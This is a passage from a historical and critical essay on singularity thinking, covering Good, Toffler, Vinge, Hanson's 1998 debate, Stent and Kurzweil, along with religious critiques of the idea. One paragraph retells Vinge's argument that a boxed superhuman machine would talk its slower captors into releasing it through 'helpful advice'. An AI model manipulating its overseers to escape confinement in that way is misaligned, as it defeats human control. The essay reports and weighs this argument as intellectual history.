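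Good's best-known version came six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A machine that beat everyone at chess, physics and law but was a mediocre engineer would not qualify, so the argument relies heavily on the assumption that such a machine will exist. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

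He then observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it could therefore design something better than itself. The premise is sound for design, but building the new machine may also take experiments, materials and a factory, and a cleverer designer still has to wait for those.

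The weak step in Good's argument is the next one, where he wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, leaving human intelligence far behind. If each new machine is also a better designer than the last, the reasoning can repeat without end, but the total gain could still be small. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than the original, the next 5% more capable than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more capable than the one before, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the original.

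An explosion therefore needs a further assumption about how quickly the gains shrink. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each designer can always produce a successor 10% more capable than itself, ability grows without limit. Good gave no argument for this assumption, and Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned his word "unquestionably". Researchers now use models of self-improving AI to try to estimate how quickly the gains shrink.

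Good also left out how long each round would take. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with medicine making giant strides every month. He was describing rapid progress, not infinite growth, and he offered 1978 as a guess without deriving it from a curve.

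Good concluded from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Popular quotations often omit this condition, as the version on the website organism.earth does, which makes Good sound far more confident about the outcome than he was. He also opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. James Barrat, whose Gizmodo article on Good highlights both lines, reports that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

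Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

Good wrote most about society in his 1962 essay. He expected the main machines to cause unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots, and overpopulation by eliminating disease. The machines would have to suggest remedies for both problems. He wanted a single oracle under the control of the United Nations, and imagined that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

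Good wrote almost nothing about belief. In his 1965 paper, he said that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is too vague to check. He came closest to discussing belief in 1962, when he joked that if the machines' suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", the world would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*. He evidently thought that people would defer to a machine partly because of how it looked. He left open whether they would still believe in God, democracy or hard work.

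### Toffler and future shock

The American journalist Alvin Toffler was more interested in how people would cope. In *Future Shock* (1970), which sold millions of copies, he described a condition caused by "too much change in too short a time". To show how unusual the present was, he divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People had spent some 650 lifetimes in caves, printed books had existed in any number only during the last six, and most goods in daily use dated from the 800th.

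Toffler knew Ogburn's theory of cultural lag and added that the overall pace of change matters too, because people can adapt only so fast. In his view, even welcome changes do harm if they come too quickly, and past some point people become disoriented, make bad decisions and fall ill.

For evidence, Toffler relied on a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967 to measure how much readjustment various events demand. They asked 394 people to rate 43 events against marriage, which they fixed at 50 points. The death of a spouse scored 100, divorce 73, moving house 20 and Christmas 12. A person's points for a given period add up to a total in "life change units". Pleasant events count as well as unpleasant ones, which suited Toffler because he took the total as a measure of change itself.

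Toffler emphasized a study in which Rahe and his colleagues scored thousands of American sailors before a voyage and then followed their medical records at sea. Men with higher scores fell ill more often, but the correlation was only 0.118, so the scores accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness (the square of the correlation). Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the wider literature in *Science* in 1976 and found that correlations were usually below 0.3, which means the scores usually accounted for less than 9% of the variation.

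The scale has other faults. Several items, such as changes in sleeping or eating habits, may be symptoms of an illness that has already begun. In 1975 Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer reported a finding more damaging to Toffler, that distress was associated with undesirable events but hardly at all with desirable ones. If they are right, people suffer from misfortune rather than from change itself.

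Later work has confirmed that stress can make people ill. In 1991 Sheldon Cohen, David Tyrrell and Andrew Smith gave volunteers nose drops containing cold viruses, and about 47% of the most stressed developed colds, compared with 27% of the least stressed. However, they counted only life events that the volunteers said had affected them badly.

The events on the scale also have little to do with the pace of technology. A villager in 1400 was far more likely than an American in 1970 to lose a young spouse or a child, and so would often have scored higher, even though tools barely changed in that period. Toffler expected people to move house increasingly often, as part of a general loosening of ties. In the late 1960s, nearly a fifth of Americans moved each year. By the early 2020s, after the arrival of personal computers, the internet and smartphones, the share had fallen to about 8%.

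Toffler had more to say about belief than Good did. He thought that people overwhelmed by change respond in one of four ways: they deny that anything is happening, keep up with their own narrow field and ignore the rest, cling harder to the routines and convictions that used to work, or seize on a single idea that seems to explain everything. If he was right, rapid change could strengthen old creeds as easily as destroy them, a useful correction to Adams, who had expected the mind to leap ahead. But Toffler supported the four types mainly with anecdotes, and because they cover keeping old beliefs, adopting new ones and paying no attention, almost any reaction would fit one of them.

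## Vinge's essay of 1993 and the end of old ideas of the self

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he told a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that the change would undo the idea of a separate self and much of ordinary morality. Good had earlier predicted an intelligence explosion but had written almost nothing about its effect on belief.

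### Four paths to a superhuman mind

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence could arrive in four ways:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

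Vinge took the number of paths as a reason for confidence, but that depends on whether they can fail independently. If the four paths were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. But Vinge acknowledged that all of them except biology depend largely on better hardware, so three would be blocked together if hardware stopped improving.

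Vinge also based his dates on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge gave almost the same range, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Some at the workshop thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in 15 years and the larger in 50, around 2042.

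Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines would run such simulations faster still, and could use them to design more intelligent machines. Vinge thought the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the breakthrough, or even a day or two. In 2007 someone asked him how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," he answered, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which promotes long-term thinking.

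The economist Robin Hanson, who organised a debate on the essay in 1998, thought this argument tied the rate of progress too closely to the speed of the brains or computers doing the thinking. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. He added that computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades, yet chips had kept improving at about the same pace because each generation was harder to design. Vinge's analogy makes a large speed-up believable, since one has happened before, but it gives no reason to expect the change to take days instead of decades.

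### Why he thought no one could prevent it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among everyone able to build the technology. Vinge assumed that such an agreement would fail.

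Vinge also rejected the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think in about half a minute of his captors' time, and would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Builders could instead put rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

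Five years later, Vinge was warier of this kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky had said in Hanson's debate that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge replied that he felt like shouting yes, but that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true.

### How the approach would change people's outlook

In the 1993 essay, Vinge asked how the approach of the singularity would "spread across the human world view". He expected critics of machine intelligence to be well received for some time, because no computer yet had the power of a brain. Science fiction writers would be among the first to feel the change. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now they felt "an opaque wall" only decades away, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to beings they could not portray. Other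 artists would face the same difficulty. Vinge also expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving productive work to a shrinking elite, until the long-predicted technological unemployment arrived.

Vinge also predicted that even the most radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing in the 1960s, new ideas seemed to take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 the delay seemed "more like eighteen months".

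The evidence for this is Vinge's own impression, and he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version he published that winter, keeps the general claim but omits the eighteen months. His own idea, which he had described in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, took some twenty years to become familiar outside science fiction and computing. People also do not necessarily believe an idea that has become commonplace. Most Europeans know what reincarnation is, but few organise their lives around it.

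### Copying and merging minds

The singularity troubled Vinge most because it "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being". Losing first place to machines seemed to him a lesser problem. To explain why, he distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that only runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a deeper kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He then argued that the self as we know it would not survive even the best possible outcome, in which people themselves become strongly superhuman and immortal.

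Vinge's argument begins with immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If it kept growing, it would eventually become so much greater than the person it started as that it might feel little kinship with that person.

Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at rates far above speech and to vary the rate as they wished. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, while he thought a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million. If two minds could exchange thoughts as easily as two parts of one brain, the boundary between them would become a matter of degree. Pieces of a self could be copied or merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

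Vinge concluded that such a world would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame depends on minds being isolated and unchanging, with only narrow links between them. For example, if a thief copied himself and one copy merged with the victim, a court would struggle to decide whom to punish and who should get the money back. If a voter could make a thousand copies of herself on the eve of an election, "one person, one vote" would no longer settle who may vote.

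Vinge expected new rules to replace the old ones, and suggested that they might distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between minds. He also recalled I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us, though he could not find the source.

In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in Hanson's debate, Vinge offered two models for life without fixed selves. The first was bacteria, which pass genes between widely different types, so a useful gene can survive even when the bacteria that carried it lose out to competitors. The second was companies, which merge, split and change size, and what the losers knew usually survives. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes that would join together for a hard problem and then break up into smaller souls, "perhaps of merely human size". This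 frightened him because it undermines the persistent self, but he also thought it less cruel than ordinary evolution, because losing would not mean dying.

The comparison with companies weakens Vinge's conclusion about morality. Courts have long dealt with companies that merge and divide, and a company that absorbs another normally takes on its debts. Rules about responsibility can therefore be amended to work without permanent persons. Buddhists have taught for more than two thousand years that there is no permanent self, and they have a detailed moral code. The technology Vinge predicted would probably damage ideas that depend on counting and tracking individuals, such as property, punishment, voting and personal salvation, but it would do less damage to the belief that causing pain is wrong.

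The argument also concerns the beliefs of the beings who merge. Vinge allowed that some people might stay as they are, and he gave no reason why they would stop believing that they each have a soul.

### From "smarter than us" to "unknowable"

Vinge often stated the prediction horizon in its strong form. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The best early test of this claim is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, including Good, who was not among the 13 who did. Vinge answered each commenter, and an open debate followed for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

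Several commentators named constraints that would apply to any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that a superhuman machine would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light, and that mathematicians have proved that no efficient method exists for certain computing problems. He added that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

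The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if many independent superhuman agents competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. Because people would build the first of these agents, he also thought a forecaster who knew the builders' values could guess what the machines would pursue, unless the builders made a serious mistake. Max More, another philosopher, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms.

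Hanson attacked the comparison with animals, arguing that a goldfish cannot understand us because it cannot handle abstract ideas at all. People can, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, even if they could not follow it in detail. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought that even insects do better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly that flees from large animals in effect predicts, well enough to stay alive, that a person might catch it.

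Finney's example also supports part of Vinge's claim. The butterfly's instinct works against a hand or a net, which behave much like any other predator, but fails against insecticide because nothing in the butterfly's past resembles it. Constraints such as the speed of light rule out some futures but leave a very large number open, and the ones that matter most to us could be ones we have not thought of. *Re: The Singularity*, a message posted to a mailing list in July 1998, describes Vinge's worry this way, distinguishing between failing to predict which possibility will occur and failing to imagine the possibilities at all.

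Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he agreed with Nielsen that some clearly stated goals would stay out of reach. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person and would simply have extraordinarily good intuition.

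Hanson accepted the milder wording and said that the remaining dispute was about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Yudkowsky defended Vinge's view but complained, in a message quoted by Hanson (1998), that it was too abstract to debate without a specific model. In another message, Yudkowsky said that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. This description protects the claim from objections to Vinge's reasoning but gives no evidence for it.

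The strong claim, that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, would also rule out Vinge's forecast about belief. If it were true, we could not know that minds there will merge or that good and evil will not apply to them. His forecast depends on the milder claim he settled for in 1998.

### Stent's golden age and the end of progress

Vinge also described what he would expect if no singularity came. He took the picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, who had argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress brings itself to an end. Dickerson and Delbrück, two Caltech scientists, gave the book mixed reviews, which appeared side by side.

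Stent held that people brought up in insecurity acquire a drive to master the world, which he called the will to power. In his view, progress makes life more secure, so each generation passes on less of this drive, and progress slows. He also thought the arts were running out of rules to break, chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, physics was becoming too expensive, and future mathematics might be too hard for the human brain. He saw the beats and hippies as early signs of an age in which most people, like the Polynesians as he pictured them, would live without hard work or much ambition.

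Stent was therefore predicting that beliefs would change profoundly but gradually, as an easy life weakened convictions about work and achievement. Max Delbrück found Stent's case for a limit to progress persuasive. Richard Dickerson answered by pointing to the invention of farming around 9000 BC, which also freed many people from a daily struggle for food. He imagined a scholar of hunting at that time lamenting that herdsmen would waste their leisure. Instead, the surplus food supported craftsmen, and later cities and writing. The evidence since 1969 supports Dickerson. Scientific research has grown enormously, and biology, which Stent thought almost finished, has produced genome sequencing and gene editing.

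Vinge imagined a similar golden age, but in his version people stay ambitious and cannot write the software. In 1998 he proposed, half seriously, a law under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount of effectiveness, so a machine a million times more powerful would gain only six of these increments. Even exponential growth in hardware would bring slow, steady gains and no runaway.

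In his 2007 talk, Vinge called a future without a singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, large software projects collapse, no one can make good use of better chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. He pictured elderly programmers in 2040 wandering their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was. After that might come a golden age like Stent's, though he thought repeated cycles of disaster and recovery much more plausible. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

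### The record to December 2026

Shortly before the period in which Vinge expected the singularity, the novelist Bruce Sterling called it "an end-of-history notion" that was becoming dated, and said that the world was still intelligible, according to the Long Now Foundation (2004). Vinge (2010) kept his predicted dates for the singularity, but said that he knew no more than before about what the world would be like after it.

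The window has four years left. AI has overtaken people in some fields, but Vinge's later definition requires it to surpass them "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system has done that. His forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 is harder to judge, because they might have the means for years before using them.

In the essay and in his later replies and talks, Vinge listed signs that would show which way things were heading:

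| Sign | What it would point to | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers build the most powerful systems by methods closer to biology than to ordinary programming | Singularity | Yes: developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules |
| Automation reaches higher-level jobs | Singularity | Yes, in translation, programming and mathematics |
| Lasting technological unemployment | Singularity | Not so far: US unemployment was 7% in March 1993 and below 5% throughout 2025 |
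| Research no longer suffers from a shortage of skilled people | Singularity | Not clearly: AI companies still compete hard for researchers |
| Hardware levels off in the early 2000s | No singularity | Partly: processor clock speeds stalled around 2005, but total computing power kept growing |
| Demand for better hardware dries up | No singularity | No: AI has greatly increased it |

Technical developments mostly support Vinge's predictions, including the turn to methods closer to biology, which he had called "a powerful clue" in 1998. Lasting unemployment has not appeared. His main prediction about belief depends on copying and merging minds, which so far is possible only with machines. Engineers routinely run many copies of the same AI model, and they sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers. No one has copied or merged a human mind, so people have not yet had to decide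 which copy of a person owes that person's debts.

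## Kurzweil, and the charge that the singularity is a religion, from 1999

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to the merging of minds that frightened Vinge. Kurzweil made his name with a reading machine for blind people, and he says he began studying trends in technology to work out when to launch his inventions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave dates by which machines would equal people and then merge with them. He also wrote at length about death, God and the purpose of life, and critics replied that his forecast was a religion expressed in technical language.

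### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress accelerates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he explained that a single technology improves in an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then move to a new technology with more room to improve.

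Suppose vacuum tubes can improve a thousandfold before they reach their limit, transistors then improve a thousandfold again, and each technology lasts twenty years. Each technology's improvement slows as it nears its limit, but performance across the series still grows exponentially, doubling about every two years.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in 49 machines, starting with the equipment that processed the 1890 American census. The machines used five successive technologies, the last being the silicon chip. Computing power for a given price grew at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

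His model of this has two equations. Computing power, *V*, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use:

*V* = *aW*, d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together they make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate rise exponentially. The solution he prints has time squared in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than his equations imply, but even the faster growth they imply stays finite in every year.

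The result depends heavily on the first equation. Suppose spending stays constant. If knowledge has to quadruple before computing power doubles, computing power rises by the same amount each year. If doubling knowledge quadruples computing power, the curve becomes hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a definite date. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But people tend to make the easier inventions first, which would tend to slow growth.

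He also extends the law to technology as a whole. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years, and he gets more by assuming that the doublings speed up. Neither figure means much without a unit of progress. Kurzweil points to the shrinking gaps between turning points, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but the gaps may shrink partly because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones.

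The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that such acceleration soon becomes absurd. After the fifteenth cycle, about 27 years ahead, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into about eight hours. His figures match a series in which each cycle takes half as long as the one before, starting from about fourteen years. Kurzweil's basic rule is milder than this hyperbolic series. If the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the rate doubles every decade, the first repeat of the century takes about twelve and a half years and the second about six and a half. The fifteenth takes nearly a year, which would still be astonishing but is a pace people could live through.

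### The dates 2029 and 2045

An exponential curve has no special year, so Kurzweil chose thresholds. He estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In the 2005 book he used a rounder 10¹⁶. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as ten billion brains, and a year's worth of new computers to have a billion times the power of all human brains. He therefore set the singularity at 2045. The choice of a billion is arbitrary, and if he had chosen a million, the date would have been about ten years earlier, assuming one doubling a year.

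Kurzweil also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on this prediction. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews.

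Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and he still held to them in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), from the Hungarian news site itmania.hu. Reports often misstate the computing threshold behind these dates. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, ties the 2029 forecast to machines that perform a trillion operations a second. A supercomputer reached that speed in 1996, and Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's speed is 20,000 times higher.

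Several of his intermediate forecasts have already come due or soon will:

| Forecast | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches one brain (2 × 10¹⁶) by 2010 | Three years late, in 2013 |
| Chip makers can no longer shrink transistors after 2019 | Wrong so far: they still do, more slowly |
| Computers read and understand text in the 2010s | A few years late |
| $1,000 buys the power of one brain around 2023 | Missed: about tenfold short at the low precision AI uses, several hundredfold at ordinary precision |
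| Scientists finish reverse-engineering the human brain by the late 2020s | Far off: the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, got a full wiring diagram in 2024 |
| Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain from inside by 2030 | No sign of it |

Kurzweil was roughly right about what computers would do, expected their price to fall somewhat sooner than it did, and was badly wrong about brain science and tiny robots. The last two errors matter for his 2045 prediction because he defines the singularity as a merger of people and machines, and intelligent machines could arrive on time without any way to join them to people.

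### Modis and Allen

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long. He prefers the S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but cannot exceed 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, compared with 32 for a true exponential. After ten years it has reached 506, compared with 1,024, and after twenty years 999, compared with more than a million. Data from the first five years could hardly show which curve was right. Modis argued that where Kurzweil expects explosive growth, a logistic process has only about a hundredfold growth left.

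Kurzweil had already accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve. He compared this to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. But he argued that technology as a whole draws on its own growing store of tools and on human ingenuity, and that computing won't reach its physical limits for more than a century. So the two men disagree about whether a better technology will always be ready when the old one stops improving.

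That has happened repeatedly in computing, but not always. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers in the 1950s. Concorde then doubled the speed of those jets, but it stopped flying in 2003, and passengers now cross the Atlantic no faster than in 1960. Even in computing, the successor that Kurzweil expected, three-dimensional circuits built from carbon nanotubes, has not replaced silicon. Engineers have instead made many silicon processors work in parallel, and companies have spent far more on them.

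Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045. They expected progress in understanding the brain to slow, rather than speed up as Kurzweil's law predicts, because each discovery reveals more that needs explaining. They called this the "complexity brake".

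In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book. He argued that software improves quickly too, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took a minute in 2003. Better methods accounted for a 43,000-fold gain in speed, and faster processors for a thousandfold gain. He also argued that the brain can't be endlessly complex, because its design has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression.

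The planning problem is a striking example, but only one. The genome argument is weaker, because a short set of rules can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also depends on the cells that read the genome and on years of experience. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon answered more simply that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it.

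The leading AI systems of 2026 support Cannon's general point, though nobody made them by scanning brains. Their neural networks learned from text and other data, and acquired abilities that no one had programmed. Allen and Greaves seem to have been right that brain science would progress slowly, but wrong about how much AI depended on it. Kurzweil, though more optimistic, made the same mistake when he called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software.

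### Death, God and meaning

Kurzweil uses the word "Singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. He denies that being one involves a system of beliefs, but the views he lists in the 2005 book look very like one. He holds that death is a tragedy, that the purpose of life is to create and appreciate ever more knowledge, and that the purpose of the universe is to become more intelligent.

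Kurzweil sees "deathist rationalization" as a main role of traditional religion, by which he means presenting death as a good thing because people could do little about it. He expects medicine to make this unnecessary. Present knowledge would keep people healthy until biotechnology could slow their ageing, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanotechnology could stop it. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Kurzweil now expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, the point at which science would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Gefen found scientists intrigued but far from convinced. From 1840 to 2000, life expectancy for women in the longest-lived country rose by about three months a year, so the pace would have to at least quadruple to reach Kurzweil's target.

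Even if it did, religion might lose less than Kurzweil supposes. People who did not age would still die in accidents. Buddhists traditionally seek release from endless rebirth, so a treatment that kept people alive for ten thousand years would hardly make their teaching obsolete. Kurzweil also gives no evidence that past gains in lifespan weakened faith.

Kurzweil is vaguer about God. He notes that monotheists describe God as infinitely knowledgeable, intelligent, creative and loving, and argues that evolution moves towards these qualities without ever reaching infinity. In his view, people and their machines would eventually spread intelligence through the universe's matter until it became conscious. He therefore calls freeing thought from biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking".

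The book puts several of these ideas into a dialogue between Kurzweil and Bill Gates, the other co-founder of Microsoft. (Other dialogues in the book feature Darwin and Freud, so this one may not be a transcript.) Gates agrees with Kurzweil "99 percent" but calls his optimism "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion", and proposes that it keep respect for consciousness from the old religions and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. Gates suggests that it needs a charismatic leader, but Kurzweil says that such leaders belong to the old model, and they joke about a charismatic operating system instead. When Gates asks whether this religion has a God, Kurzweil replies, "Not yet, but there will be."

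Gates thinks machine consciousness would be of a different type from ours, because computers can merge instantly and people cannot. Kurzweil sees human separateness as a limitation to overcome. He regards a person as a pattern, since the body constantly replaces its material, but he admits that this leads to a puzzle. If someone copied him while he slept, the copy would not be him. If surgeons replaced his brain piece by piece, he would seem to survive, yet the final result would be the same as the copy. He leaves the puzzle unsolved, saying only that he still thinks of himself as a pattern.

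Kurzweil also predicts that people will come to accept machines as conscious, though he insists that no objective test could settle the matter. He expects machines to be clever enough to convince people, to make them laugh and cry, and to get angry with doubters. This prediction is about what people will believe, so it could come true whether or not any machine is conscious.

He forecasts a less abrupt change in general belief than his language about the singularity suggests. As technological acceleration becomes more obvious, he expects people to give up the common view that life is short and nothing fundamental will change. He does not explain why people who noticed the acceleration would adopt his philosophy instead of fitting the new technology into their own. Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members see the technological transformation of humanity as compatible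 with their church's teaching that people can become like God.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Some evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture, in which Christ will lift the faithful to heaven before a time of great suffering. In his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", applying the idea to people who hope to upload their minds into computers. The joke lasted because it summed up a serious charge, that clever unbelievers had reinvented millennialism, the expectation of a near, total and collective transformation of the world.

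Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in "Apocalyptic AI" (2008) and a 2010 book of the same name. He compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, and found the same main features. The right-hand column shows how each appears in Kurzweil's 2005 book:

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil |
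|---|---|---|
| Alienation from a divided world | Good and evil are at war, and the faithful suffer | "Obsolete genetic programs" and an ageing body hold the mind back |
| A guaranteed outcome | God directs history | The singularity is the "inevitable next step" in evolution |
| A new world | God establishes a heavenly kingdom | Intelligence fills the universe |
| New bodies | The dead rise in purified bodies | People change their bodies at will or leave biology behind |

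Kurzweil's new world and new bodies closely match those of the ancient writers. The alienation matches less well, because many ancient writers belonged to persecuted peoples, while Kurzweil is a wealthy inventor who received a medal from the president. His forecasts also lack a last judgement, in which God rewards the righteous and punishes the wicked, which was the main point of the story for many ancient believers. Geraci argued that such books help win prestige and money for research in robotics and AI, but he did not conclude that the forecasts were false.

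The sociologist James Hughes, who had led the World Transhumanist Association, was a friendlier critic. In a 2008 chapter on millennial thinking about catastrophic risks, he borrowed three categories from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ suddenly returns and puts it right. Postmillennialists expect people to gradually improve the world before he returns, and amillennialists take the promised thousand years symbolically. Hughes also separated utopian from apocalyptic expectations, and described messianic ones, in which a special person or group brings about the change.

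Hughes's types are useful because each is prone to a different mistake. Someone who expects rescue may neglect practical problems, someone who expects doom may give up, and a group that thinks it alone can save the world may excuse its own bad conduct. Kurzweil is closest to the postmillennialists, since he thinks human work brings the new age, and he shares the philosopher Max More's worry that waiting for the singularity could make people passive. But he also believes that two world wars did not slow technology, which leaves rather little role for human choices.

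The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose proponents also hoped to perfect humanity. They argue that the promise of utopia drives companies to build AI that can do everything. They say that no one can properly test such a system for safety, and that the promise draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

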